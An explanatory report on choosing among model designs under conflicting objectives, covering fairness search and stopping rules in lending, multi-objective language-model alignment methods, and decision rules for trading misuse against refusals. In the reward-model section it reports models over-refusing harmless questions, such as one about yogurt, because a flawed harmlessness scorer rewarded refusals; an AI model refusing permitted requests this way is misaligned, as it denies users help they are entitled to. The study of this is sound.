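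Even where the search worked, it often missed the best of the 100 models. On Adult, it chose the model with the smallest disparity on new data in 30% to 73% of trials. On German Credit, it did so in at most 1.75% of trials, compared with 1% for picking at random. Honest developers will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for this. Punishment would also give developers a reason not to keep records of rejected designs.

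### When to stop retraining

A lender can always train one more model, so Hays and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. The lender fixes a training procedure, keeps only models that are accurate enough, and tracks the smallest disparity so far, *u*. It also sets γ, the smallest average reduction in disparity that would justify training another model.

The expected gain from one more model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't exceed *u*, because a disparity can't fall below zero. After *t* models, the average probability that the next one sets a new record is 1/(*t* + 1), since each of the *t* + 1 models is equally likely to be the best. But a lender that decides when to stop after seeing the results needs a bound that holds at every point in the search. Hays and colleagues prove that, with probability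 at least 1 − δ, the chance of a new record never exceeds

*p*ₜ = 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)), for *t* of 2 or more.

The lender stops as soon as *u* × *p*ₜ is below γ. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes the smallest disparity so far is 10 points.

| Models trained | Average chance of a new record | Upper bound on the chance | Upper bound on the expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
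| 10 | 9.1% | 43.9% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.10 |

When the lender stops searching, it can tell a court with at least 95% confidence that one more model would on average reduce the disparity by no more than γ. With real data, this also requires assuming that the part of the best model's apparent advantage due to chance measurement error does not shrink as the search finds better-looking models.

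The guarantee applies only to the next model, so the whole search can cost more than it is worth. Suppose each model costs $1,000 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction in disparity at $10,000, so γ is 0.1 points. If the lowest disparity found is 10 points, the rule stops after 985 models, which cost $985,000 to train. Eliminating the disparity would have been worth only $100,000. The imbalance would be similar at other training prices, because a lower price also lowers γ, which prolongs the search. If the lender can assume that better models are rarer than worse ones, the bound on the improvement halves, and about 450 models are enough.

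The expense hardly matters for small models. Hays and colleagues trained about four million of them and estimate that renting the computers would have cost about $165. They ran experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, using three common types of model. For each experiment, they drew 3,000 records from a larger dataset and treated that dataset as the whole population, so they could compare the rule with the true expected gain.

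The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20 points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another was hundredths of a percentage point in every combination. Under the stopping rule, training generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and the rule did worse for logistic regression and on the mortgage data. Real lenders may have hundreds of thousands or millions of records. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

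A lender can also get this certificate for a poor training procedure. When Hays and colleagues switched to Fairlearn, a software package that builds a fairness limit into training, the whole range of disparities fell. A lender that had stopped retraining its ordinary models would have missed this improvement. A court should therefore ask why the lender chose that procedure and those inputs before giving the certificate much weight.

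### Estimating the frontier from outside

Plaintiffs have a harder task than lenders or employers because they rarely have the firm's data or computing power, and the firm may claim trade secrecy to deny them access to its model. Cen and colleagues propose a way for plaintiffs to show that a better model exists without training it. Plaintiffs need test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the firm's model and the amount of data used to train it.

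The plaintiff trains several small models, each with a different penalty on disparity, and plots each model's loss (a measure of prediction error) against its disparity. The best of them form the frontier for small models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula in which a larger model or more data lowers this curve by the same amount at every level of disparity. Seven small models could be enough to fit the formula, though more would be better.

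Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with a disparity of 5 points have a loss of 0.50 at 10,000 parameters and 0.45 at 40,000. If the part of the loss that depends on model size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, quadrupling the size halves that part, so it fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the remaining 0.40 doesn't depend on size. At four million parameters and the same disparity, the loss would be 0.405. If the employer's model has four million parameters, a loss of 0.42 and a disparity of 12 points, the estimate implies that a model of the same size exists with a lower loss and less than half the disparity.

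Cen and colleagues call the method conservative, because the small models a plaintiff finds can't be better than the true frontier. But they also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed points. Such a curve may also lie below the true frontier, in which case the plaintiff would be claiming an alternative that doesn't exist.

The experiments behind the method are also limited. They used one kind of synthetic data, with 10,000 records and 20 input features, and varied the model's size but not the amount of data. The formula matched the results well, but several sets of constants fit about equally well and might give different predictions for a much larger model. Cen and colleagues don't know whether courts would accept the estimate as proof. They suggest that if courts don't, the estimate could still support a request for access to the firm's model and data, which seems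 the more realistic use for now.

### Training language models for many trade-offs

Most developers can't retrain a language model a thousand times, so they need a way to generate candidates that takes less computing. The most direct method is to choose a weight for each objective, train a model to maximise the weighted sum of the scores and repeat this for other weights. The scores come from *reward models*, separate models that learn to rate responses. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 11 training runs and 102 hours on one graphics processor to cover 11 pairs of weights on harmlessness and helpfulness.

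Methods from 2023 onwards reduced the number of runs by training one model per objective and combining the results. Rewarded Soups, for example, averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weight given to each objective. Lee and colleagues covered the same trade-offs this way in 18.5 hours. But the intermediate models are computed by a formula rather than trained, so they may not be the best available for their weights.

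A third approach is to train a single model that takes the weights as an instruction. In Lee and colleagues' version, MAESTRO, a request begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model learns to give responses that score well at those weights. The developer has to decide which weights to train the model on. If 10% of the weights are hard to score well on, a model that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard ones raises its average by 0.8 points. Training for a good average can therefore make the model worse for users with unusual preferences.

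MAESTRO draws its training weights from a probability distribution that changes during training. At each step, it generates responses at various weights, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the weights with low scores. It then updates the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues also tried three fixed distributions. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for trading off humour against helpfulness, so a developer couldn't safely pick a fixed distribution in advance.

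The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to compare MAESTRO with four other methods that need less compute than separate training runs. On BeaverTails, a dataset built around unsafe requests, MAESTRO's weighted score for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76 at its worst weight, while the best of the other four scored 0.41 at its worst. MAESTRO also covered the largest area of trade-offs and took only nine hours to train. On a summarisation task, its lead in area covered was far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and another method scored higher at its worst weight. The two objectives barely conflicted on that task, so MAESTRO had little to improve.

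The training program looks for weights with low scores, but the model can't always do better at those weights. In the running example, the best of the five designs has a weighted harm of 7.4 at the users' weight, 8.0 at the regulator's and 11.0 at the developer's. A program that looked for the highest weighted harm would concentrate on the developer's weight of 0.5, even if no other model could do better there. Comparing each result with the best achievable one would avoid this, but finding the best achievable result is the part that takes the most computation.

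Within a single training run, minimising a weighted sum of losses can favour steps that make one objective worse. Suppose one step lowers the loss on misuse by 3 units and raises the loss on refusals by 2, while another lowers both by 1. With weights of 0.8 on misuse and 0.2 on refusals, the first step reduces the weighted loss twice as much as the second. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method, RACO, adjusts each step in favour of the objective that would make the least progress. It learns directly from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other on a given objective, and needs no reward model.

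RACO caps each objective's share of the adjustment at that objective's weight, to stop the adjustment from overriding the user's weights. If the adjustment would give misuse a 30% share and refusals 70%, and the user's weights are 80% and 20%, the cap cuts refusals to 20% and leaves misuse at 30%, so the ratio becomes 60 to 40. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with three families of models. They also prove that the method approaches points where no small change to the model would improve every objective at once, but a different training run could still produce a model that dominates the result.

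### Designs that weighted sums miss

Training separate models on weighted sums can't produce a design like C, which lies above the line between B and D. Trying more weights doesn't help, because every choice of weights leads to A, B or D. Lee and colleagues note that MAESTRO's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation.

A developer can find the missing designs by setting a limit on one harm. For example, C has the least misuse among designs that refuse at most 10% of legitimate requests. Hays and colleagues' search similarly sets a minimum accuracy and then looks for the smallest disparity. Limits are easy to apply to finished models but harder to apply during training. Developers commonly raise the penalty on refusals when they exceed the limit and lower it when they don't. At any moment, training is still optimizing a weighted sum, so it may swing between models like B and D without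 settling on one like C. The developer should therefore test intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one.

### What the reward models measure

The frontiers in Lee and colleagues' study are measured in reward scores. The harmlessness scorer is a small language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one a person would consider less harmful. It doesn't measure what anyone does with an answer. The humour scorer is a classifier that in practice gives higher scores to short, casual replies.

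A scorer of this kind can reward a model for causing harm. When Lee and colleagues gave harmlessness a high weight, models trained on one dataset refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second scorer not used in training penalised them. In the running example, such a refusal harms a legitimate user.

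Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails a cleaner test because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusing them is correct. But in their example from that dataset, a person asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refuses to answer. With equal weights, it lists some animals and advises the person to check local laws and get a licence. Hunting is legal in many places, so the second answer seems better for the user and hardly more dangerous to anyone else.

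Faulty scorers can also exaggerate the conflict between objectives. On the two datasets of user requests, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that disagreement reflects a real conflict, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question is both more useful and more harmful. But if the harmlessness scorer also gives higher scores for refusing the yogurt question, it creates a trade-off where people face none, and a developer may conclude that reducing misuse requires more refusals than it does.

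Before adding a newly trained model to the list, the developer should measure its harms with the same prompts and judges used for the existing designs. The scores are still only a proxy for injury to people. The misuse rate counts all harmful answers equally, though one that anyone could find in a library adds less danger than one that supplies the missing step in an attack. If the developer can tell these two kinds of answer apart, it should record them as separate harms, because a new model might lower the total by refusing only the questions whose answers are in a library.

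## Choosing one of the remaining designs

If several undominated designs remain when the search stops, the developer still has to pick one. In the running example, the candidates are A, B, C and D, and the weight on misuse is between 0.3 and 0.8. The developer can ask the stakeholders more questions or apply a *decision rule*, which picks a design without narrowing that range. The table shows how the designs do under four common rules, with each column's winner in bold.

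| Design | Worst-case weighted harm | Maximum regret | Weighted harm at 0.55 | Share of weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.0 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 17% |
| B | **12.2** | 4.8 | **10.7** | **43%** |
| C | 12.4 | **4.4** | 11.7 | 0% |
| D | 16.4 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 40% |

### Worst case and maximum regret

The worst-case rule finds each design's maximum weighted harm across the feasible weights, then picks the design with the lowest maximum. It picks B, whose weighted harm is never above 12.2. The rule is easy to explain, and its ranking of two designs never depends on a third.

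Its weakness is that it ignores every weight except the worst one. Suppose the developer adds a design that answers 12.1% of misuse requests and refuses 12.1% of legitimate ones. The new design's weighted harm is 12.1 at every weight, so it would replace B as the winner, although B is better at 97% of the weights in the range.

The regret of a design at a given weight is the difference between its weighted harm and that of the best candidate at that weight. The regret rule picks the design with the smallest maximum regret,

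R(X) = max over *w* of [H(X, *w*) − min over Y of H(Y, *w*)].

A design's regret is always highest at one end of the range of weights, because at each weight it is the largest of several linear differences. C's regret is 3.5 at the users' weight and 4.4 at the regulator's, while B's is 4.8 and 1.2. The rule therefore picks C, whose maximum of 4.4 is lower than B's 4.8. This limits how much anyone could regret the choice after learning the right weight. If the developer had already removed C because it is never the best design, the same rule would pick B.

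C's advantage is also small, because its maximum regret is 0.4 points lower than B's. If every weight between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally likely, C's average regret is nearly double B's (2.0 points compared with 1.1).

### Central weights and shares of weights

A third rule picks the design with the lowest weighted harm at a central weight, such as the midpoint of the range (0.55) or the average of the three stakeholders' weights (0.53). B has the lowest weighted harm at both weights. Minimising expected weighted harm is the same as minimising weighted harm at the average weight, because weighted harm is linear in *w*. B has the lowest expected weighted harm whenever the average weight is between 0.5 and 0.71.

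Exaggeration can shift the midpoint just as it can shift the average. If the users claimed a weight of 0.1, the midpoint would fall to 0.45 and D would win.

The fourth rule, SMAA, picks the design that is best at the largest share of weights. B wins with 43%, just ahead of D with 40%. These shares assume that all weights are equally likely, but what that means depends on how the analyst expresses the weights. The analyst could instead ask how many points of refusals are as bad as one point of misuse, and the stakeholders' answers would run from 0.43 to 4. If all values in that range are equally likely, A and B tie at 42% and D gets 16%. If the analyst asks how many points of misuse are as bad as one point of refusals, the range is 0.25 to 2.33, and D wins with 64% when all values in it are equally likely.

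Under SMAA, similar designs also take shares from each other. Suppose the developer adds a stricter version of B that answers 7% of misuse requests and refuses 16% of legitimate ones. It is best at weights between 0.67 and 0.73, which reduces B's share to 33%, so D wins with an unchanged 40%. Salo and Hämäläinen give a similar case where adding a third option puts the previous loser first.

### Units again

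The worst-case and regret rules compare weighted harms at different weights. Like averaging, they therefore give results that depend on which loss the analyst treats as equally bad for every party.

| What is equally bad at every weight | Lowest worst case | Lowest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| One point of each harm together | B | C |
| One point of refusals | A | B |
| One point of misuse | D | D |

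In the second row, the regulator's weighted harm becomes 4*m* + *r*, while the users' is 0.43*m* + *r*. The regulator has the largest numbers, so the worst-case rule picks the regulator's favourite, A. In the third row, the users have the largest numbers, so the rule picks their favourite, D.

### Bargaining between stakeholders

A bargaining rule avoids this problem by comparing each party's result with how that party rates the other designs. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest minimising the largest *relative* loss. A party's relative loss is how much worse the chosen design is than the party's favourite, divided by the gap between the party's favourite and least preferred designs. Multiplying all of a party's harms by ten doesn't change this ratio.

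| Design | Users' loss | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 45% | 0% | 14% |
| C | 33% | 17% | 52% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The largest loss is 45% for B and 52% for C, so B wins. Salo and Hämäläinen also suggest that a group could agree on a limit beforehand, for example that no member loses more than a quarter of what their favourite design would give them. If each party measures this from its least preferred design, none of the four designs meets the limit. No mixture meets it either. The best one sends about 76% of traffic to B and the rest to D, and the users and the regulator each lose 35%. The group would have to relax the limit or look for a better design.

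The best-known bargaining rule is the one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let *d*ₖ be party *k*'s weighted harm if the parties fail to agree, and Hₖ(X) its weighted harm from design X. The rule picks the design with the largest product of gains,

(*d*₁ − H₁(X)) × (*d*₂ − H₂(X)) × (*d*₃ − H₃(X)).

Rescaling one party's harms multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. The choice does depend on what would happen without an agreement. If the assistant would not launch, every legitimate request would go unanswered, and the rule picks B. If the developer would release it without safeguards, so that it answered every request, the rule picks D. The regulator has the most to lose from an unprotected release, which weakens its bargaining position. The rule may predict what negotiators would accept, but a threat to release a dangerous product is a poor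 reason to give the public a less safe design.

### What the disagreement means

Most of these calculations favour B, but the number of rules that favour a design isn't evidence for it, because several of the rules are variations on the same idea. In the first table, only the regret rule picks C, and the margins between B and C are small under both that rule and the worst-case rule. The practical question is whether to accept C's effects on the parties, which stakeholders can discuss more usefully than the general merits of regret. Compared with B, C is 1.3 points better for the users, 0.5 points worse for the developer and 3.2 points worse for the regulator.

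Stakeholders can also use rules to hide self-interest, as Salo and Hämäläinen warn. In the example, the users could argue for the optimistic rule, which picks the design with the lowest best-case harm and gives D. The regulator could argue for the worst-case rule and fix the value of one point of refusals, which gives A. Each could defend its proposal without mentioning the design it prefers.

The parties should therefore agree on both the units and the rule before anyone sees the scores. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest central values for recurring decisions with modest stakes, and more precautionary rules, such as the worst-case rule, when stakes and uncertainty are high. A public chat assistant that might help someone plan an attack seems to call for a more precautionary rule.

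### Asking another question

The developer may not need a rule if one more answer would nearly settle the choice. Suppose a single official has to choose and knows only that her weight is between 0.3 and 0.8. Without further information, the lowest maximum regret is 4.4. The table shows how much regret could remain after she chooses between two designs, assuming the developer then picks the design with the lowest maximum regret.

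| Question | Regret after the less helpful answer |
|---|---|
| B or D? | 1.2 |
| C or D? | 1.2 |
| B or C? | 1.3 |
| A or D? | 1.9 |
| A or C? | 2.6 |
| A or B? | 3.5 |

The best first question is whether she prefers B or D. If she picks D, her weight is at most 0.5, and D has no regret because it is the best design throughout that remaining range. If she picks B, she implies that a point of misuse is at least as bad as a point of refusals. Only A and B are then undominated, and B's maximum regret is 1.2 points. Asking whether she prefers C or D also limits regret to 1.2 points, but up to 0.8 points remain if she picks D.

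Asking first about A and B is much less useful. If she prefers B, her weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.71, and the developer would still have to consider D.

If the answer to the first question is B, asking about A and B would settle the choice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes. With a weight of 0.8 and the traffic assumed earlier, 1.2 points of weighted harm is as bad as answering another 150 misuse requests a day. An hour of an official's time is a small burden by comparison. Salo and Hämäläinen advise continuing only while the expected improvement in the decision is worth at least what it takes to obtain it. They recommend calculating maximum regret to judge this, even for people who reject it as a rule for choosing.

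A simple model of theirs shows why exact answers are often unnecessary. It has two criteria and a continuous range of options on a quarter circle, so the squares of an option's two values sum to 1. The decision maker knows that the first criterion matters more, and an optimistic rule picks the option with the highest possible value. Suppose the first criterion's true weight is twice the second's. With no upper limit on the ratio of the weights, the rule picks the option that is best on the first criterion alone and loses 10.6% of the attainable value. Stating that the ratio is at most 4 reduces the loss to 2.4%, and a limit of 2.5 reduces it to 0.3%.

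With a short list of designs, the benefit of narrowing a range comes in jumps rather than gradually. Narrowing the official's range from 0.55–0.70 to 0.60–0.65 would achieve nothing, because B is already the best design throughout the wider range.

Salo and Hämäläinen also advise using one type of question throughout. Mixing types can give an analyst more information about some weights than about others, which may put an option at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its merits.

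If the developer asks all three stakeholders the same question, the range will not change, because the users will pick D and the regulator will pick B. The regret of 1.2 becomes relevant only if the users come to accept, perhaps after hearing from victims of misuse, that misuse matters at least as much as refusals.

### Evidence from simulations

Simulations can show which rule does best on average when the researcher knows the true weights but the rule doesn't use them. In a 2001 comparison of this kind, Salo and Hämäläinen reported that rules based on central values tended to lose the least value. They caution that the result depends on assumptions, including that the options' scores are uncorrelated. Designs that are different settings of one filter violate that assumption.

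Salo and Hämäläinen also found a flaw in the usual way of setting up these tests. The researcher draws true weights at random, then creates an interval around each true ratio by dividing and multiplying it by the same number. If the true ratio is 2 and the number is 2, the interval runs from 1 to 4. The true ratio is always the square root of the product of the two ends, so a rule that aims for the middle has an unfair advantage. Real people may give intervals with their true view near one end. Salo and Hämäläinen conclude that choosing between rules needs more research.

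Some newer rules are proposed without a test. *Ranking Alternatives on the Basis of a Dominance Intensity Measure*, by Mateos, Jiménez and colleagues, ranks options by adding up how strongly each one beats or loses to every other over the range of weights. In the running example, every pair among A, B, C and D changes order within the range, so the formula amounts to comparing weighted harm at the midpoint and picks B.

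They applied it to 13 ways of disposing of surplus American weapons plutonium, judged on 37 attributes. Sealing the plutonium in ceramic scored 2.586, and a similar method using glass scored 2.583. The paper gives no reason to think the 0.003 gap is meaningful, and says a simulation comparing the rule with its rivals still needs to be done.

### Training for the worst case

Developers can also apply a worst-case rule while training a model, rather than when choosing among finished ones. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from Nash learning from human feedback. This method uses estimates of how often people prefer one response to another, and trains a model whose responses win as often as possible against the strongest competitor. The estimates can represent circular preferences, which a single score per response cannot.

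The estimated preferences may be wrong, or the people who use the model may differ from those who rated it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore let an opponent choose both the competing responses and the preferences, and train the model to do well against the worst combination. The opponent can change the estimated preferences only within a budget, ρ, which limits their total distance from the original estimates. Turning a 52% preference into a tie adds about 0.0008 to this distance, while doing the same to a 75% preference adds about 0.14, so narrow majorities are easier to erase. Solving the problem exactly is computationally hard, so they train on an approximation and prove limits on its error when each prompt has a fixed, finite list of responses.

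They first tested the idea on 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses in a circular pattern of preferences and one very narrow majority. When the training and test budgets matched, the robust method had a better worst-case result than ordinary Nash training on all 60 prompts. It closed between 91% and 97% of the gap to the best achievable result.

However, preparing for too much disagreement made results worse. A model trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than an ordinarily trained one when the real change was only 0.05 or 0.10, and at 0.05 it did worse on every prompt. A very wide feasible weight set causes a similar problem, because a cautious rule then guards against views that nobody holds.

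In a second experiment, the researchers simulated three groups of raters, who preferred detailed, short or balanced continuations of film reviews. They trained the models on the average preferences, then varied how much each group counted. The robust model beat the ordinary one under at least 76.6% of the resulting preferences at every setting in their main comparison. The smallest training budget did best, so extra caution did not help.

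In a third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise posts. The robust model won 57.7% to 73.2% of comparisons in five of six configurations and tied in the sixth. However, the judges were three other language models, and the researchers state that none of the experiments verifies their theoretical guarantees.

Someone must also choose ρ. The paper suggests that experts or users set it, or that developers calculate it from the amount of data. The second approach works for sampling error, but developers can't use the amount of data to decide how much protection to give a minority of raters.

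### When there may be no right weight

Elicitation and regret both suggest that a correct weight exists but is unknown. Some philosophers reject this for certain choices. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Its example is Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if he knew all the consequences, he might not be able to tell which is better.

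The *small improvement test* is the traditional way to detect such cases. Suppose an official prefers neither B nor D, and the developer then improves B so that it refuses 13% of legitimate requests instead of 14%. If she still has no preference, the original B and D weren't equally good, because the improved B would then have to be better than D.

The philosopher Ruth Chang describes some options of this kind as "on a par", meaning that they can be compared and matter to a similar degree, but none is better and they aren't equal. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends her idea from one person to several stakeholders. It argues that the choice becomes political because stakeholders differ in their interests and power. It also argues that mathematical methods alone can't resolve the choice, and that developers need to deliberate with the people affected.

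In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) reaches a similar position from proofs that certain convincing ethical principles can't all hold in one complete ranking of outcomes. The principles form a circle, with each requiring one outcome to be at least as good as the next. Eckersley proposes that AI systems in high-stakes settings use a *partial order*, which can leave two outcomes unranked relative to each other. He proves that leaving only one comparison in the circle unranked is not enough, because the other comparisons would still determine it.

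His other proposal is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Suppose someone insists on safety over honesty, honesty over autonomy and autonomy over safety. Every ranking violates at least one of these demands, so the probabilities of violating each demand add up to at least 1, and at least one of the three probabilities must be a third or more. With *n* demands in a circle, at least one must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated.

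Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices. An agent that minimises a weighted sum always finds a winner or a tie, and one that lists undominated options can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one in which the worse option has some small advantage. He suggests giving an agent several sets of weights and having it report a preference only if all of them agree. With the three stakeholders' weights, such an agent would prefer B to E and report every choice among A, B, C and D as hard.

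This is very close to dominance over a family of utility functions. Wang says it differs from robust optimisation because robust optimisation assumes one correct set of weights exists. But the agent's answers would be the same on either interpretation. The small improvement test has a similar limitation, since an official who doesn't know her weight could also fail to choose between D and a slightly better B. Defenders of *epistemicism*, which Wang describes as a minority view, hold that in every hard choice, one option is better and we don't know which.

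The interpretation matters mainly for what to do next. If the official has an unknown weight, more questions should reveal it. If she has none, answering them may create a new preference, which the analyst shouldn't present as a discovery. In that case, maximum regret measures the strongest objection from any viewpoint that counts as reasonable, rather than a possible mistake.

Someone who accepts all this can still defend using a rule, because the developer can't avoid consequences by declining to choose. Eckersley lists several responses for an agent that is torn, none of which he considers ideal: doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, searching harder for a better option and treating the options as equal. Not launching the assistant would leave all legitimate requests unanswered, which is worse for all three stakeholders than any of the four designs. A rule can be useful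 even if it doesn't identify the best design, because it can give people who disagree a way to settle the matter that none of them controls.

For an agent that has probabilities, one of Eckersley's suggestions is to choose the option most likely to be best if it leads the second by a chosen margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. If we treat the shares of weights as probabilities, B leads D by only 3 percentage points, so an agent that required a 10-point margin would ask for supervision.

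A rule also prevents a series of individually reasonable changes from making things worse. Suppose the official has no preference between B and D and switches from B to D. A year later, she has no preference between D and a version of B that refuses 15% of legitimate requests, and switches again. Her new design is worse than B. She can avoid this by refusing to switch to any design that is dominated by one she gave up earlier, if the earlier design is still available.

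### Who decides and what to record

Wang distinguishes three ways to handle a hard choice that an AI agent has identified: hand it to a human, pick arbitrarily, or let the agent revise its own objectives until it has a preference. The third may be dangerous, because an agent that can change its objectives may adopt ones that people don't share. Handing every choice to a human is impractical for a self-driving car, which has to act immediately. People have time to deliberate when they choose a design before launch, so there is little reason to leave that choice to a machine.

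Wang notes that choosing at random partly releases the decision maker from accountability, and a coin toss would be a poor justification to give the victims of an attack.

The developer has a stake in the outcome and shouldn't decide alone. The regulator could reasonably set outright limits, a panel that includes users and people at risk from misuse could agree on the range of weights and the rule, and the developer could measure the designs and apply the rule. Wang describes a similar division of work in research on allocating donor livers. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, showed which ones no other policy dominated, and left the choice among those to the policy community. In the running example, a limit of 10% on misuse would leave A and B as the undominated designs. The worst-case and regret rules would then both pick B, even with weights from 0.3 to 0.8.

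Dobbe and colleagues want stakeholders to be able to challenge a decision after launch as well. They treat dissent as feedback, because it can show that the developer has left out a concern or defined the problem badly. They ask developers to make explicit commitments about how the system should operate, so that others can hold the developers to account.

For that to work, the developer needs to write down more than the name of the winner:

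- the harm scores, the units and the range of weights, with the statements that produced them
- the rule, the date on which the parties agreed to it, and whether anyone had seen the scores by then
- the result under the other rules the parties considered, including the margin over the second-best design
- each party's weighted harm from the chosen design and from its own favourite
- any objections, and the name of the person who made the final decision
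- the events that would reopen the choice, such as a new design or a revised score.

The record for B should show that the users would have preferred D by 4.8 points and that C would have won under the regret rule. Users who later object can then argue about the weight or the rule without first reconstructing how the developer decided.
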